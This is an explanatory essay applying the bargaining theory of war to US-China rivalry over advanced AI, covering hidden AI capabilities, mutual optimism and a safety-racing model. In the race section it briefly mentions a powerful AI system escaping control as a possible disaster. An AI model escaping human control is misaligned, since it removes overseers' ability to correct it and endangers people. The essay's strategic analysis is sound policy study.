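# The bargaining theory of war and AI-driven shifts in power

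## Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

The bargaining theory of war in political science treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states that want the same thing, such as a province or influence over a neighbour, could fight over it, or they could divide it, trade it or pay for it. Fighting kills people and destroys wealth whichever side wins, so the theory's central question is why states ever fight when they could settle. *Rationalist explanations for war* (James Fearon, 1995) gave this question the form that most later work uses. The same reasoning applies to the competition between the United States and China over advanced AI, which could change the two states' relative strength, possibly quickly.

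### The puzzle

Some scholars explain why costly wars recur by arguing that leaders are irrational, and neglect the costs or misjudge the results of their actions. Others point out that the leaders who order wars often enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon thinks both accounts matter in practice, but he sets them aside to ask whether war could still happen between states whose leaders count all the costs and act for the state as a whole. Slantchev (2005), in his lecture *Causes of War*, explains why it makes sense to start with such leaders. War is easier to explain when leaders act in anger or blunder. If even clear-headed leaders sometimes fight, then war has more basic causes, which goodwill and mutual understanding would not remove.

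Suppose two states fight for a year and the war ends with the border fifty kilometres further west. Both would have done better to move the border at the start and skip the fighting. This holds even for a victor who gained more than it lost, because it could have had the same land without the losses. Economists would say that war is inefficient ex post, meaning that once it is over, both sides can see an outcome they would have preferred.

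Fearon argues that even when a leader is right that war is better than the status quo, it may not be better than every settlement the other side would accept. Many historians think most wars were wanted, because the leaders on each side weighed the likely gains and losses and judged the gamble worthwhile. Fearon objects that this compares war with the status quo instead of with possible settlements. Both governments know in advance that fighting will bring losses, so unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake, they have a reason to look for a deal that avoids those losses.

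### The bargaining range

A little algebra shows that such a deal exists. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1 in total, and let x be the share that state A receives, so that state B receives 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything; otherwise B does. War costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, both measured in the same units as the stake. What each side can expect from fighting is then:

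A's value for war = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a

B's value for war = (1 − p) − b

A prefers any share above p − a to fighting. B prefers a settlement when its own share, 1 − x, is larger than 1 − p − b, which rearranges to x < p + b. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

p − a < x < p + b

This set of settlements is the bargaining range. Its width is (p + b) − (p − a) = a + b, the total cost of the war, so the range cannot be empty as long as fighting costs anything.

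Suppose states A and B dispute a good worth 1. A would win a war with probability p = 0.6, and A would lose a = 0.10 by fighting while B would lose b = 0.15. War is then worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B, for a total of 0.75, so it would destroy 0.25. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.50 to 0.75, and its width equals the value war would destroy. If they settle at 0.60, A gets 0.60 instead of 0.50, and B gets 0.40 instead of 0.25.

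The costs a and b are measured relative to the value of the stake. Fearon notes that they reflect how much each side values winning as well as how much damage it expects. If two states expect to lose the same number of soldiers, the one that cares more about the province has the smaller cost. Political scientists call a state's willingness to bear costs or risks over what is in dispute its resolve. A highly resolved state has a low a or b, so it holds out for more, and the bargaining range between two highly resolved states is narrow.

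The range also depends on military strength. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the costs stay the same, the range rises to between 0.70 and 0.95. A share of 0.60, which A would have accepted before, is now worse for A than war. Slantchev concludes that force shapes a peaceful settlement even when nobody uses it, since neither side will accept less than it could expect to gain by fighting. A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning. The rising state is the one whose chance is growing, and the other is the declining state.

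When p is close to 0 or 1, the bargaining range can reach the limits of the stake. If p = 0.95 and b = 0.15, B's limit, p + b, is 1.10, which is more than the whole stake, so B would give up everything to avoid a war.

The algebra does not determine which settlement within the range the two sides will reach. With the original numbers, A would like 0.75 and B would like to concede only 0.50, and every gain for one is a loss for the other. Both sides want to avoid war but disagree over the terms, so even a government that wants peace has good reason to bluff.

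### What the result assumes

The result assumes, among other things, that the stake can be divided finely enough for some feasible settlement to fall inside the bargaining range. This is usually true of land, money and influence, but it may not be true of a throne.

Fearon assumes only that both states understand there is a single true probability, p, that A would win, even if their estimates of it differ. But if each is confident of victory, each will demand more than the other will concede, and they may fail to see the range of deals that both would prefer to war. If they agree on p, they can both work out where that range lies.

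The argument assumes that neither state loves risk. Roughly, each must like a certain half of the stake at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Dislike of risk widens the range of settlements that both states prefer to war. Two risk-averse states would have such settlements even if war cost nothing, because a settlement removes the gamble. A leader who loved risk would be like a compulsive gambler, willing to bet the regime repeatedly until it was lost. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he allows that Hitler may have been one.

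Finally, each state must behave as one rational actor, so that whoever decides on war also bears the losses. Real governments often do not behave this way, and Fearon offers the single rational actor as a baseline for measuring the difference.

### Anarchy and the profits of war

The bargaining range greatly weakens two familiar explanations of war. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to enforce their agreements. Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon accepts that anarchy makes war possible. But if both sides lose lives and resources whoever wins, anarchy does not explain why they would fight when they could agree on the war's likely result. Slantchev adds that anarchy cannot by itself explain why war occurs only some of the time, because anarchy is always present. Fearon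 still gives anarchy a narrower role, because it prevents states from binding themselves to certain promises.

Expected profit does not explain why two states fight either, because a deal can give both of them more than war would. In Slantchev's example, the states dispute a territory worth $10 billion. State A has a 65 per cent chance of conquering it and would spend $2 billion on the war; state B has a 35 per cent chance and would spend $1 billion. A can expect 6.5 − 2 = $4.5 billion from fighting, and B can expect 3.5 − 1 = $2.5 billion. Together they expect only $7 billion, because the war would use up $3 billion. If they avoided war and split that $3 billion evenly, A would get $6 billion and B $4 billion, each $1.5 billion more than it could expect from fighting.

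Fearon finds that the usual account of wars against a growing rival also fails to explain what stops the two states from reaching a bargain. A state that expects to weaken may well fear the future, but its rival has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still the weaker party, and could offer concessions now and later to prevent one.

### Three things that can block a deal

Fearon's first answer is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. In the earlier example, the range runs from 0.50 to 0.75 if B's cost of war is 0.15, as A believes. If B's cost is really 0.05, the range ends at 0.65. A demand of 0.70 would then leave B with 0.30, when war would bring it 0.35, so B fights. B would have liked to tell A its true cost, but a B with the higher cost would have made the same claim to get better terms, so A has little reason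 to believe it. Fearon always names private information together with the incentive to misrepresent it because, without that incentive, the two governments could correct A's mistake by talking and avoid this war.

In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose both governments know that A's chance of winning a war will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and A offers to settle permanently for 0.60 of what is in dispute. Once A is stronger, it could expect 0.70 from war after the cost of fighting, so it will want new terms, and no court will hold it to the old ones. B can foresee this, and if its expected loss of power is large enough relative to the cost of fighting, it does better to fight at once. War can follow even if A is neither aggressive nor deceitful and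 B understands A's motives, because A will still be able to demand more later.

The remaining explanation is an indivisible stake, one that the parties cannot or will not share. In Slantchev's example, the $10 billion territory consists of an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion, with desert in between. Whoever gets only the river gets less than either side expects from war, so no border will satisfy both. Yet A could take the oil, leave B the river and pay B $1 billion, which would give A $7 billion and B $3 billion. Most disputes allow some such arrangement. States can pay cash, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, link one issue to another, or draw lots; Fearon mentions that Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lottery. He therefore finds indivisibility logically sound but less convincing than the other two explanations. Where states do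 treat a stake as indivisible, he suspects that domestic politics is usually the cause. The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that such cases are fundamentally commitment problems.

Fearon also concedes that secrets and anarchy are permanent features of international politics, so neither can explain by itself why one dispute ends in war and another does not. The explanation must come from factors that vary, such as how much each side would lose by fighting or the size of a coming power shift. This makes the theory useful for thinking about a new technology such as AI, because one can ask whether it changes any of these factors, and in which direction.

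### Preventive war and preemptive attack

"Preventive" and "preemptive" war describe different problems, though people often use the words as synonyms. A declining state begins a preventive war because fighting later would go worse for it. Its leaders may be looking years ahead and may not expect an attack at all. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He gives the 1991 war over Kuwait as an illustration. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage over it.

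A state attacks preemptively because striking first is better than waiting to be attacked. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The danger comes from the advantage of shooting first and doesn't require a shift in power, so it would exist even if both men expected always to be equally good shots.

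Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common in history than preemptive ones, and cites A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Both motives were present in July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and leaders across Europe believed that striking first would bring a large advantage. Even so, Fearon finds these motives more plausible as factors that made other causes of war more dangerous than as the war's only cause.

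The distinction between preventive and preemptive attacks also applies to AI. A state that bombed a rival's data centres to stop the rival from pulling ahead over the next few years would be carrying out a preventive attack. If it launched a cyberattack tonight because it believed the rival would launch one tomorrow, the attack would be preemptive.

### Advanced AI and the two main competitors

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across most tasks. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might take many years or only months. Officials use "super intelligence" more loosely. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to a White House statement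 reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two governments planned to hold by November. The term in that name therefore refers to AI in general.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. In the model, this means p rises close to 1 and stays there. As the example with p = 0.95 showed, a state with such a lead may not need to fight, because the others would rather concede. But a state that sees its rival approaching this lead is an extreme case of a declining state, and a fast takeoff would leave it little time to negotiate.

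At the end of 2026 the United States leads China in AI by months, at least among models that the public can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Labs may have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be different. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in hacking ability, which has more direct military uses, for the best open-weight model, which is also Chinese. Rankings change fast. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), which also describes how American-led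 restrictions keep the most advanced chips out of China. The two governments have taken some cautious steps together. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News reported. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits how capable either side's AI may become, and the dispute over chips continues. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs among the threats to the détente. It is also unclear which of the two is the rising state, because China has been closing the gap but a fast takeoff that began in American labs could widen it again.

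## Private information: hidden AI progress

Raschka measured an American lead of about three months, but only among models the public can use. Either government may know of stronger models that it or its companies have not released, and the other can only guess at them. Such secrets are dangerous because neither government can simply tell the other the truth and expect to be believed.

### Why the two sides cannot simply ask

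A government with military secrets should realise that its rival has some too, and that its own estimate of how a war would go is therefore unreliable. If the two shared their secrets, Fearon argues, they would reach a common estimate and see which deals both preferred to fighting. They could clear up doubts about each other's resolve in the same way. In 1914 German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Honest answers might have prevented the First World War if the Germans had believed them.

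Such honesty is difficult because each state wants good terms as well as peace. It may exaggerate its strength or resolve to win concessions, or hide its strength because disclosure would help the enemy prepare or make the state look like the aggressor. Both incentives mattered in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice, since Russia had reason to say this whether or not it meant to act, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering". Meanwhile the German chancellor hid how firmly Germany was backing Austria because he feared turning British opinion and Germany's Social Democrats against him. He therefore avoided asking London direct questions, and the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until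 29 July.

Fearon also shows formally that announcements do not help if B loses nothing by making them. Every kind of B would make whichever announcement led A to demand less, so A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. A signal carries information only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to copy it. Signals that can meet this test include mobilising troops, building weapons, and making a public threat that would embarrass a leader who backed down. But mobilisation deters bluffers largely because it could start a war, so a state may have to run a real risk of war to convince its rival.

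### The risk-return trade-off

Suppose B may have a hidden AI advantage, such as a system that can disable A's air defences. If B lacks it, B is weak and A would win a war with probability 0.6. If B has it, B is strong and A would win with probability 0.3. B knows whether it has the advantage, but A does not. War costs each side 0.1.

A weak B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from war, so it will accept any demand up to 0.7. A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and will concede no more than 0.4. A expects 0.5 from fighting a weak B and 0.2 from fighting a strong one. Only two demands make sense for A, 0.4 and 0.7, because only a weak B would accept a demand in between, such as 0.5, and it would accept 0.7 as well.

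| A demands | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.4 |
| 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | B fights, A expects 0.2 |

Let q be the probability A puts on B being weak. The larger demand is better for A on average when

0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.4

which simplifies to q > 0.4. Once A puts more than 40 per cent on B being weak, it gambles on 0.7, and war follows whenever B is in fact strong. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. If A thinks the two cases equally likely, the gamble is worth 0.45 to it, which beats a certain 0.40, and brings a 50 per cent chance of war. The chance of war is highest just above the threshold, at nearly 60 per cent. Below the threshold A makes the smaller demand and there is no war at all.

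Neither side in this example is reckless, and a peaceful deal exists whether B is strong or weak. If B is strong, both sides would prefer any deal that gives A between 0.2 and 0.4 to fighting. But a weak B has good reason to pretend to be strong, since it would then keep 0.6 instead of 0.3.

The threshold equals the total cost of war divided by the sum of that cost and the difference between A's two possible chances of winning, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. A larger possible edge therefore makes A more willing to gamble. If the hidden system would cut A's chance of winning to 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29 per cent, because the safe demand would then bring A only 0.2 and A would give up less by taking the risk. This is worrying for AI because a secret advance could be large.

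The same trade-off arises when B hides its cost of war instead of its strength, and Fearon shows that A's best demand then usually carries some risk of war.

A public threat may not give B a way out, even though its leaders would lose political support at home if they retreated. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) finds that, when the stake can be divided, a state with hidden resolve can set itself apart from a bluffer only by publicly committing to so much that no settlement remains, and war follows. If it committed to less, the bluffer would copy it.

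They do find that moderate threats can reduce the risk of war without revealing anything about B. To adapt their reasoning to the numbers above, suppose both kinds of B have vowed to keep at least 0.4. A's larger demand then shrinks to 0.6. Because A now has less to gain by taking the risk, it needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that B is weak before it will gamble.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

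Some of a country's AI strength is hard to hide. Data centres show up in satellite images and use a lot of power, which helps analysts estimate how many chips a country is running. But two countries with the same chips may have very different algorithms, and outsiders cannot tell from a chip count how capable their models are or how their armed forces use them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They add that existing assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so even a government's knowledge of its own models is unreliable.

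Foreigners can test an AI model once a company releases it, but a model kept inside the laboratory is harder to judge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists ways to learn about secret projects, including hacking, spies, unintended leaks and whistleblowers. It rates hacking for this purpose as moderately feasible and one to three years away.

States also hide their military and diplomatic uses of AI. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that they have strategic reasons to conceal the models and data they use in security work, and even their evaluation standards. Suppliers also face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures. Governments have the same reason to stay silent whether their military AI is unreliable or works very well, so a rival may miss serious weaknesses as well as strengths.

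Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived, since stealing a model reveals the rival's progress and helps the thief catch up. But espionage can also widen the gap in what the two sides know if one side is better at it, as happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, much of the disagreement came from what Japan knew and Russia did not. Japan's intelligence service had a clear view of Russian forces in the region, and its leaders understood how far their own largely untested army had improved. Russia made no real concessions because it thought Japan would not dare to attack.

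Most historians of the Russo-Japanese War think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But Japan could not persuade Russia that its army was good just by saying so, since Russia had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

### Capabilities that disclosure would spoil

Nuclear weapons are unusual because a state can reveal them without losing much military advantage. An enemy who knows about a missile still has little hope of stopping every warhead. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) note in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that the Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases. This openness made the balance of power easier to judge, which they consider an underrated reason for peace between the superpowers.

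Cyber weapons are more useful for fighting than for threatening, because they exploit flaws that the victim has not noticed. A threat detailed enough to convince the victim also lets it repair the flaw, while a vague threat looks like a bluff. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

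Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a secret intrusion into a rival's nuclear command system. The victim keeps making threats it can no longer carry out, and the intruder sees no reason to give way because it knows this. In the example above, the intruder is a strong B and the victim goes on demanding 0.7. Rendall and colleagues fear that AI will make such cases more common, because a state could enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already weakened it.

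The problem of hidden military capabilities predates AI. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept it secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans took years to recover even some of the ability. Secrecy can also hamper a state's own planning. So few officials may know about a classified programme that players in American war games sometimes have to trust that a secret weapon exists and works, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Leaders who plan this way may misjudge their own side's strength as well as the enemy's.

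States sometimes do better to reveal a capability than to hide it. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to disclose a capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the rival can respond effectively. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. It had other ways of listening, and it could expect the Soviet air-defence forces to be slow to change their procedures. But it allegedly kept quiet about CANOPY WING, a programme for disrupting Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily.

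A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and apparently fed them false technical details. By 1988 the CIA had seen no sign of a working countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure and warns that a weapon kept completely secret may fail in battle because nobody has practised with it. A proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center is to reveal one cyber tactic so that the enemy takes the threat of others seriously.

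How far the dilemma applies to AI depends on the capability. It could be milder for a model that quickly finds new software flaws, because its owner can reveal a few as proof and still find others, as Green and Long's argument about replaceable capabilities would suggest. If an AI system makes one specific attack possible, such as by locating submarines, its owner would probably keep it hidden, as with the tracking of the 1960s. If a model speeds up weapons research, revealing it may not give the rival a flaw to repair, but the rival may still respond by racing harder or, in the worst case, attacking.

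### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

In the bargaining example, A would not have gone to war if it had known B's true strength. A race to build a dangerous technology is different, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). They study the risk of a disaster caused by neglecting safety, such as a laboratory leak or a powerful AI system that escapes control, rather than the risk of war.

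In their model two states compete to build the technology. Each starts with a research capability x, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives a 60 per cent chance of winning when m is 2, and 77 per cent when m is 6. The winner then uses the technology. With probability s this succeeds, and the winner gets 1 while the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures how much the loser minds losing to this particular rival. Otherwise a disaster occurs and both states get 0.

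Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, a strong state takes more care because it will probably win anyway. The danger comes from weak states that skimp on safety to keep up and then happen to win. When capabilities are public, safety depends mostly on the gap between the two states. Both cut safety sharply if the gap is small, but if it is large, the leader can be careful because the other has little hope of catching up.

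In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead is completely safe. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent at a gap of 0.45 and 90 per cent at a gap of 0.09.

Whether public knowledge helps overall depends on m. When luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances, and two states that know they are close have much less reason to do it. Public knowledge then lowers the total risk, mainly by discouraging states that are far behind. It raises the risk when small leads decide the race, and in the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues this change happens at about m = 6. They also find that the race never becomes more dangerous if states don't know even their own capabilities, because neither can then tell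 whether cutting corners would help.

Their historical cases loosely fit this pattern. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He was bluffing, but the United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Public knowledge would probably have slowed that race, but it had the opposite effect in the space race, where the launch of Sputnik showed Americans that they were close behind and made them hurry. Both cases are better evidence of haste than of the neglect of safety that the model describes.

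The United States and China currently look close, at least in their public models. If a fast takeoff would turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, m is high, and the model implies that openness about progress could make both sides less careful. It could also make a war over misjudged strength less likely, and nobody has yet shown which effect would be larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave bargaining out of their model because they doubt that rivals could divide so large a prize. They also assume that states cannot choose what to disclose, spy on each other or make agreements. They acknowledge that information may help more where agreements are possible, because each state could then make its restraint depend on what it sees the other doing.

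## Mutual optimism about untested AI capabilities

In the example of the hidden AI system, B knew whether it was strong and only A had to guess, but the owner of a new weapon may have to guess too. A government might have a model that can pick targets or break into computer networks and still not know how much it would help in a war, because nobody has used it in one. Even if two governments shared every secret, they can study the same untested system and reach different conclusions.

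In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey explained war mainly as a result of disagreement about strength. Studying more than 200 years of international wars, he found that leaders on both sides had usually expected to win, or that one side had expected to win and the other at least to avoid defeat. The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War* quotes his conclusion that most nations entered wars with "an unjustified degree of optimism". He called war "a dispute about measurements" of power, and thought peace came once the two sides roughly agreed on their relative strength.

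### How much disagreement rules out a deal

Two states are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability p, while B thinks A would win with probability r. A will accept any share above p − a, and B will concede any share below r + b. Some division satisfies both only if p − a is smaller than r + b, which rearranges to

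p − r < a + b

The two sides can settle only if their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by less than the combined costs of war. Suppose A puts its chance at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, with the same costs as before, 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B. A wants at least 0.60 and B will concede at most 0.55, so they cannot agree, even though war would destroy a quarter of the stake's value. If B put A's chance at 0.5 instead, the two would still be mutually optimistic, because their estimates of their own chances would add up to 1.2, but they could settle anywhere between 0.60 and 0.65.

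A state can contribute to mutual optimism without thinking it will probably win. In 1904, Japan's chief of staff gave his side only even odds against Russia, which was nearly certain of victory. If Russia put its chances at 95 per cent, the two estimates added up to 145 per cent, and a deal was possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would exceed 45 per cent of the value of what was at stake. Even Japan's estimate was partly a guess, because its army was largely untested.

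### Should rivals learn from each other's confidence?

A state learns something about its rival when it finds the rival equally willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that rational leaders would take this into account and settle. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

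Alice should decline to play with a 4, even though three of Bob's possible numbers are lower and only two are higher. Bob weighs his odds in the same way and will not play with less than a 4, so if he agrees to play, she can at best tie. He should decline with a 4 for the same reason. Once both decline with a 4, a 5 is no longer good enough either. That leaves only players with a 6, who would tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays.

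Fey and Ramsay prove the same thing for war, on the assumption that war requires both states to choose it and that either can opt for a settlement instead. Take all the situations in which both would choose to fight. On average across them, A's chance of winning must be at least its share under a settlement plus its cost of war, and the same must be true of B. The two chances add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the two conditions therefore gives

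1 ≥ 1 + a + b

which is impossible if war costs anything. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that a state usually cannot stop an attack just by preferring to talk. They consider a case where it could. B finds the current division worse than war, but A is content with it and can cancel any attack by reopening negotiations. A would then never need to concede anything, and B would have to live with the old terms forever. They find this absurd, because in reality B would attack.

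Slantchev and Tarar argue that mutual optimism causes war through the risk-return trade-off, when an optimistic A makes the larger demand and a strong B refuses it. Fey and Ramsay reply that A would learn from the refusal that B is strong, and would then want to make a better offer. This argument holds if B can only be weak or strong, but Slantchev and Tarar show that it may fail if B has more than two possible levels of strength.

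To adapt their example, suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is weak and would win with probability 0.25, a 30 per cent chance that B is moderately strong and would win with probability 0.5, and a 20 per cent chance that B is very strong and would win with probability 0.75. A's best opening demand is 0.85, which only a weak B would accept. If B refuses, A knows that B is not weak, and the chance that B is very strong rises to 40 per cent. A could then safely demand 0.35, but demanding 0.60 would give it 0.42 on average, even though a very strong B would refuse.

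Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. They find that two pessimistic states can end up fighting. The example of the hidden AI system shows that war does not require a disagreement larger than its costs. If A thinks a weak B and a strong B are equally likely, it puts its own chance of winning at 0.45, while a strong B puts A's chance at 0.30. The difference of 0.15 is less than the total cost of 0.2, so both would prefer a deal that gave A between 0.35 and 0.40 to war. But A demands 0.7 because B might be weak, and a strong B would fight rather than accept.

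Blainey's argument is therefore incomplete, because optimism alone is not enough for war between rational states that start from the same beliefs. Something about the bargaining must also stop them from correcting their estimates in time. But Fey and Ramsay concede that war may be possible even in their model if the two states start from different beliefs for reasons other than different information. This exception matters for new technology because there is little experience to bring beliefs closer together. Two insurers with a century of storm records will probably charge similar prices whatever they believed at first, but nobody has records of wars between great powers armed with advanced AI. If A starts out believing that AI favours attackers and B that it favours defenders, each can dismiss the other's confidence as a mistake.

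### Uncertainty can also make states careful

Two governments can be unsure how a war would go without disagreeing about it. If both think A's chance of winning could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and both treat it as 0.5, they can find a deal. If they dislike risk, the uncertainty gives them another reason to want one.

*How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub, 2016) suggests that states become more cautious, on average, when the outcome of a war is harder to predict. Its measure of uncertainty depends on the distribution of power among all the states that might join in. The outcome is easy to predict if one state is far stronger than the rest, but harder if several are equally strong, because one more state joining could change it. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that the probability of conflict fell from 15.6 to 9.7 per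 cent as uncertainty rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with other factors held constant. The link was weaker when Bas and Schub measured uncertainty within regions, and in some of those models it was not statistically significant.

Blainey, by contrast, thought that one side's clear superiority kept the peace better than a balance of power, according to Kirkus Reviews. But he was asking whether rivals agree about who is stronger, while Bas and Schub measure how hard a war's outcome would be for anyone to predict. Much of that difficulty comes from third parties, so their finding may not apply to doubts about a rival's AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that such doubts would make war more likely, because the two sides could not base an agreement on a shared view of their relative strength.

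Bas and Schub also tested mutual optimism more directly, in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). They found that secret alliances made conflict more likely when the allies were stronger or more numerous than the opponent expected. A state with such allies has good reason to be optimistic, and its opponent may be optimistic because it does not know about them. This supports Blainey, but it concerns a secret that one side knows, not a weapon that neither side understands.

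Leaders are often more certain than their information justifies, and *Certainty and War* (Schub 2016) finds that this can lead to war. In declassified records of American Cold War crises, certainty was associated with peace when the State Department was heavily involved and with war when presidents sidelined it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the president relied on the CIA, which confidently predicted a popular uprising. In 2003 the president relied on the Pentagon, which was similarly confident that Iraq would be stable after Saddam Hussein. Schub notes that the officials the two presidents sidelined had expressed more doubt before the fighting began, so there were reasons to question the predictions at the time. Both predictions were wrong about politics rather than the performance of weapons, and a government could likewise judge its AI weapons correctly but be badly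 wrong about how a war would go.

### From benchmarks to battlefields

A benchmark measures how well an AI model does on a fixed set of tasks, not how much the model would change a country's chance of winning a war (p). Neither Washington nor Beijing can tell from Raschka's estimate of the American lead whether p is 0.5 or 0.7. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, and warn that two sides could go to war with both thinking their chances were good. They think the danger would be especially great in a crisis, when leaders would have to interpret huge amounts of AI-generated data in very little time.

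In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon writes that even if an AI system worked out a brilliant way to use swarms of drones, a country would still need factories to build the drones and would face thousands of decisions about how to use them. Two rival governments could both be sincerely confident, one because it has the better model and the other because it can put weapons into service faster, and neither could prove its case in advance.

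Rehearsals can answer only some of these questions. Fearon points out that military planners mostly want to predict events for which no real test data exist, with a nuclear first strike as the extreme case. They have to rely on simulations, which depend on many assumptions. AI might improve the simulations, but it would be hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or seriously misleading.

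Fearon considers how AI could help China find and destroy American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could respond by making its missile launchers more mobile and harder to target. Chinese planners might expect to find the launchers while American planners expected to keep them hidden. Each side could run exercises, but only against its own idea of what the enemy would do.

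Smaller wars provide some evidence, but rivals can interpret it differently. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. Generals could therefore cite these wars to support hopes of either seizing territory or defending it.

All these doubts concern strength. *Uncertainty and incentives in crisis bargaining* finds that such doubts make a settlement harder to reach than doubts about the cost of war do. If A misjudges B's strength, it is wrong about what it would get from fighting as well as what B will accept, whereas misjudging B's costs makes it wrong only about what B will accept.

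AI could also make both sides less confident. Fearon expects AI to make it easier to break into military computer systems. Commanders might then not know whether an enemy was already inside their networks, or whether a failure came from an attack or a fault in their own systems. If this uncertainty affected both sides about equally, he thinks it could be "a mild force for peace", because starting any complex operation would be riskier.

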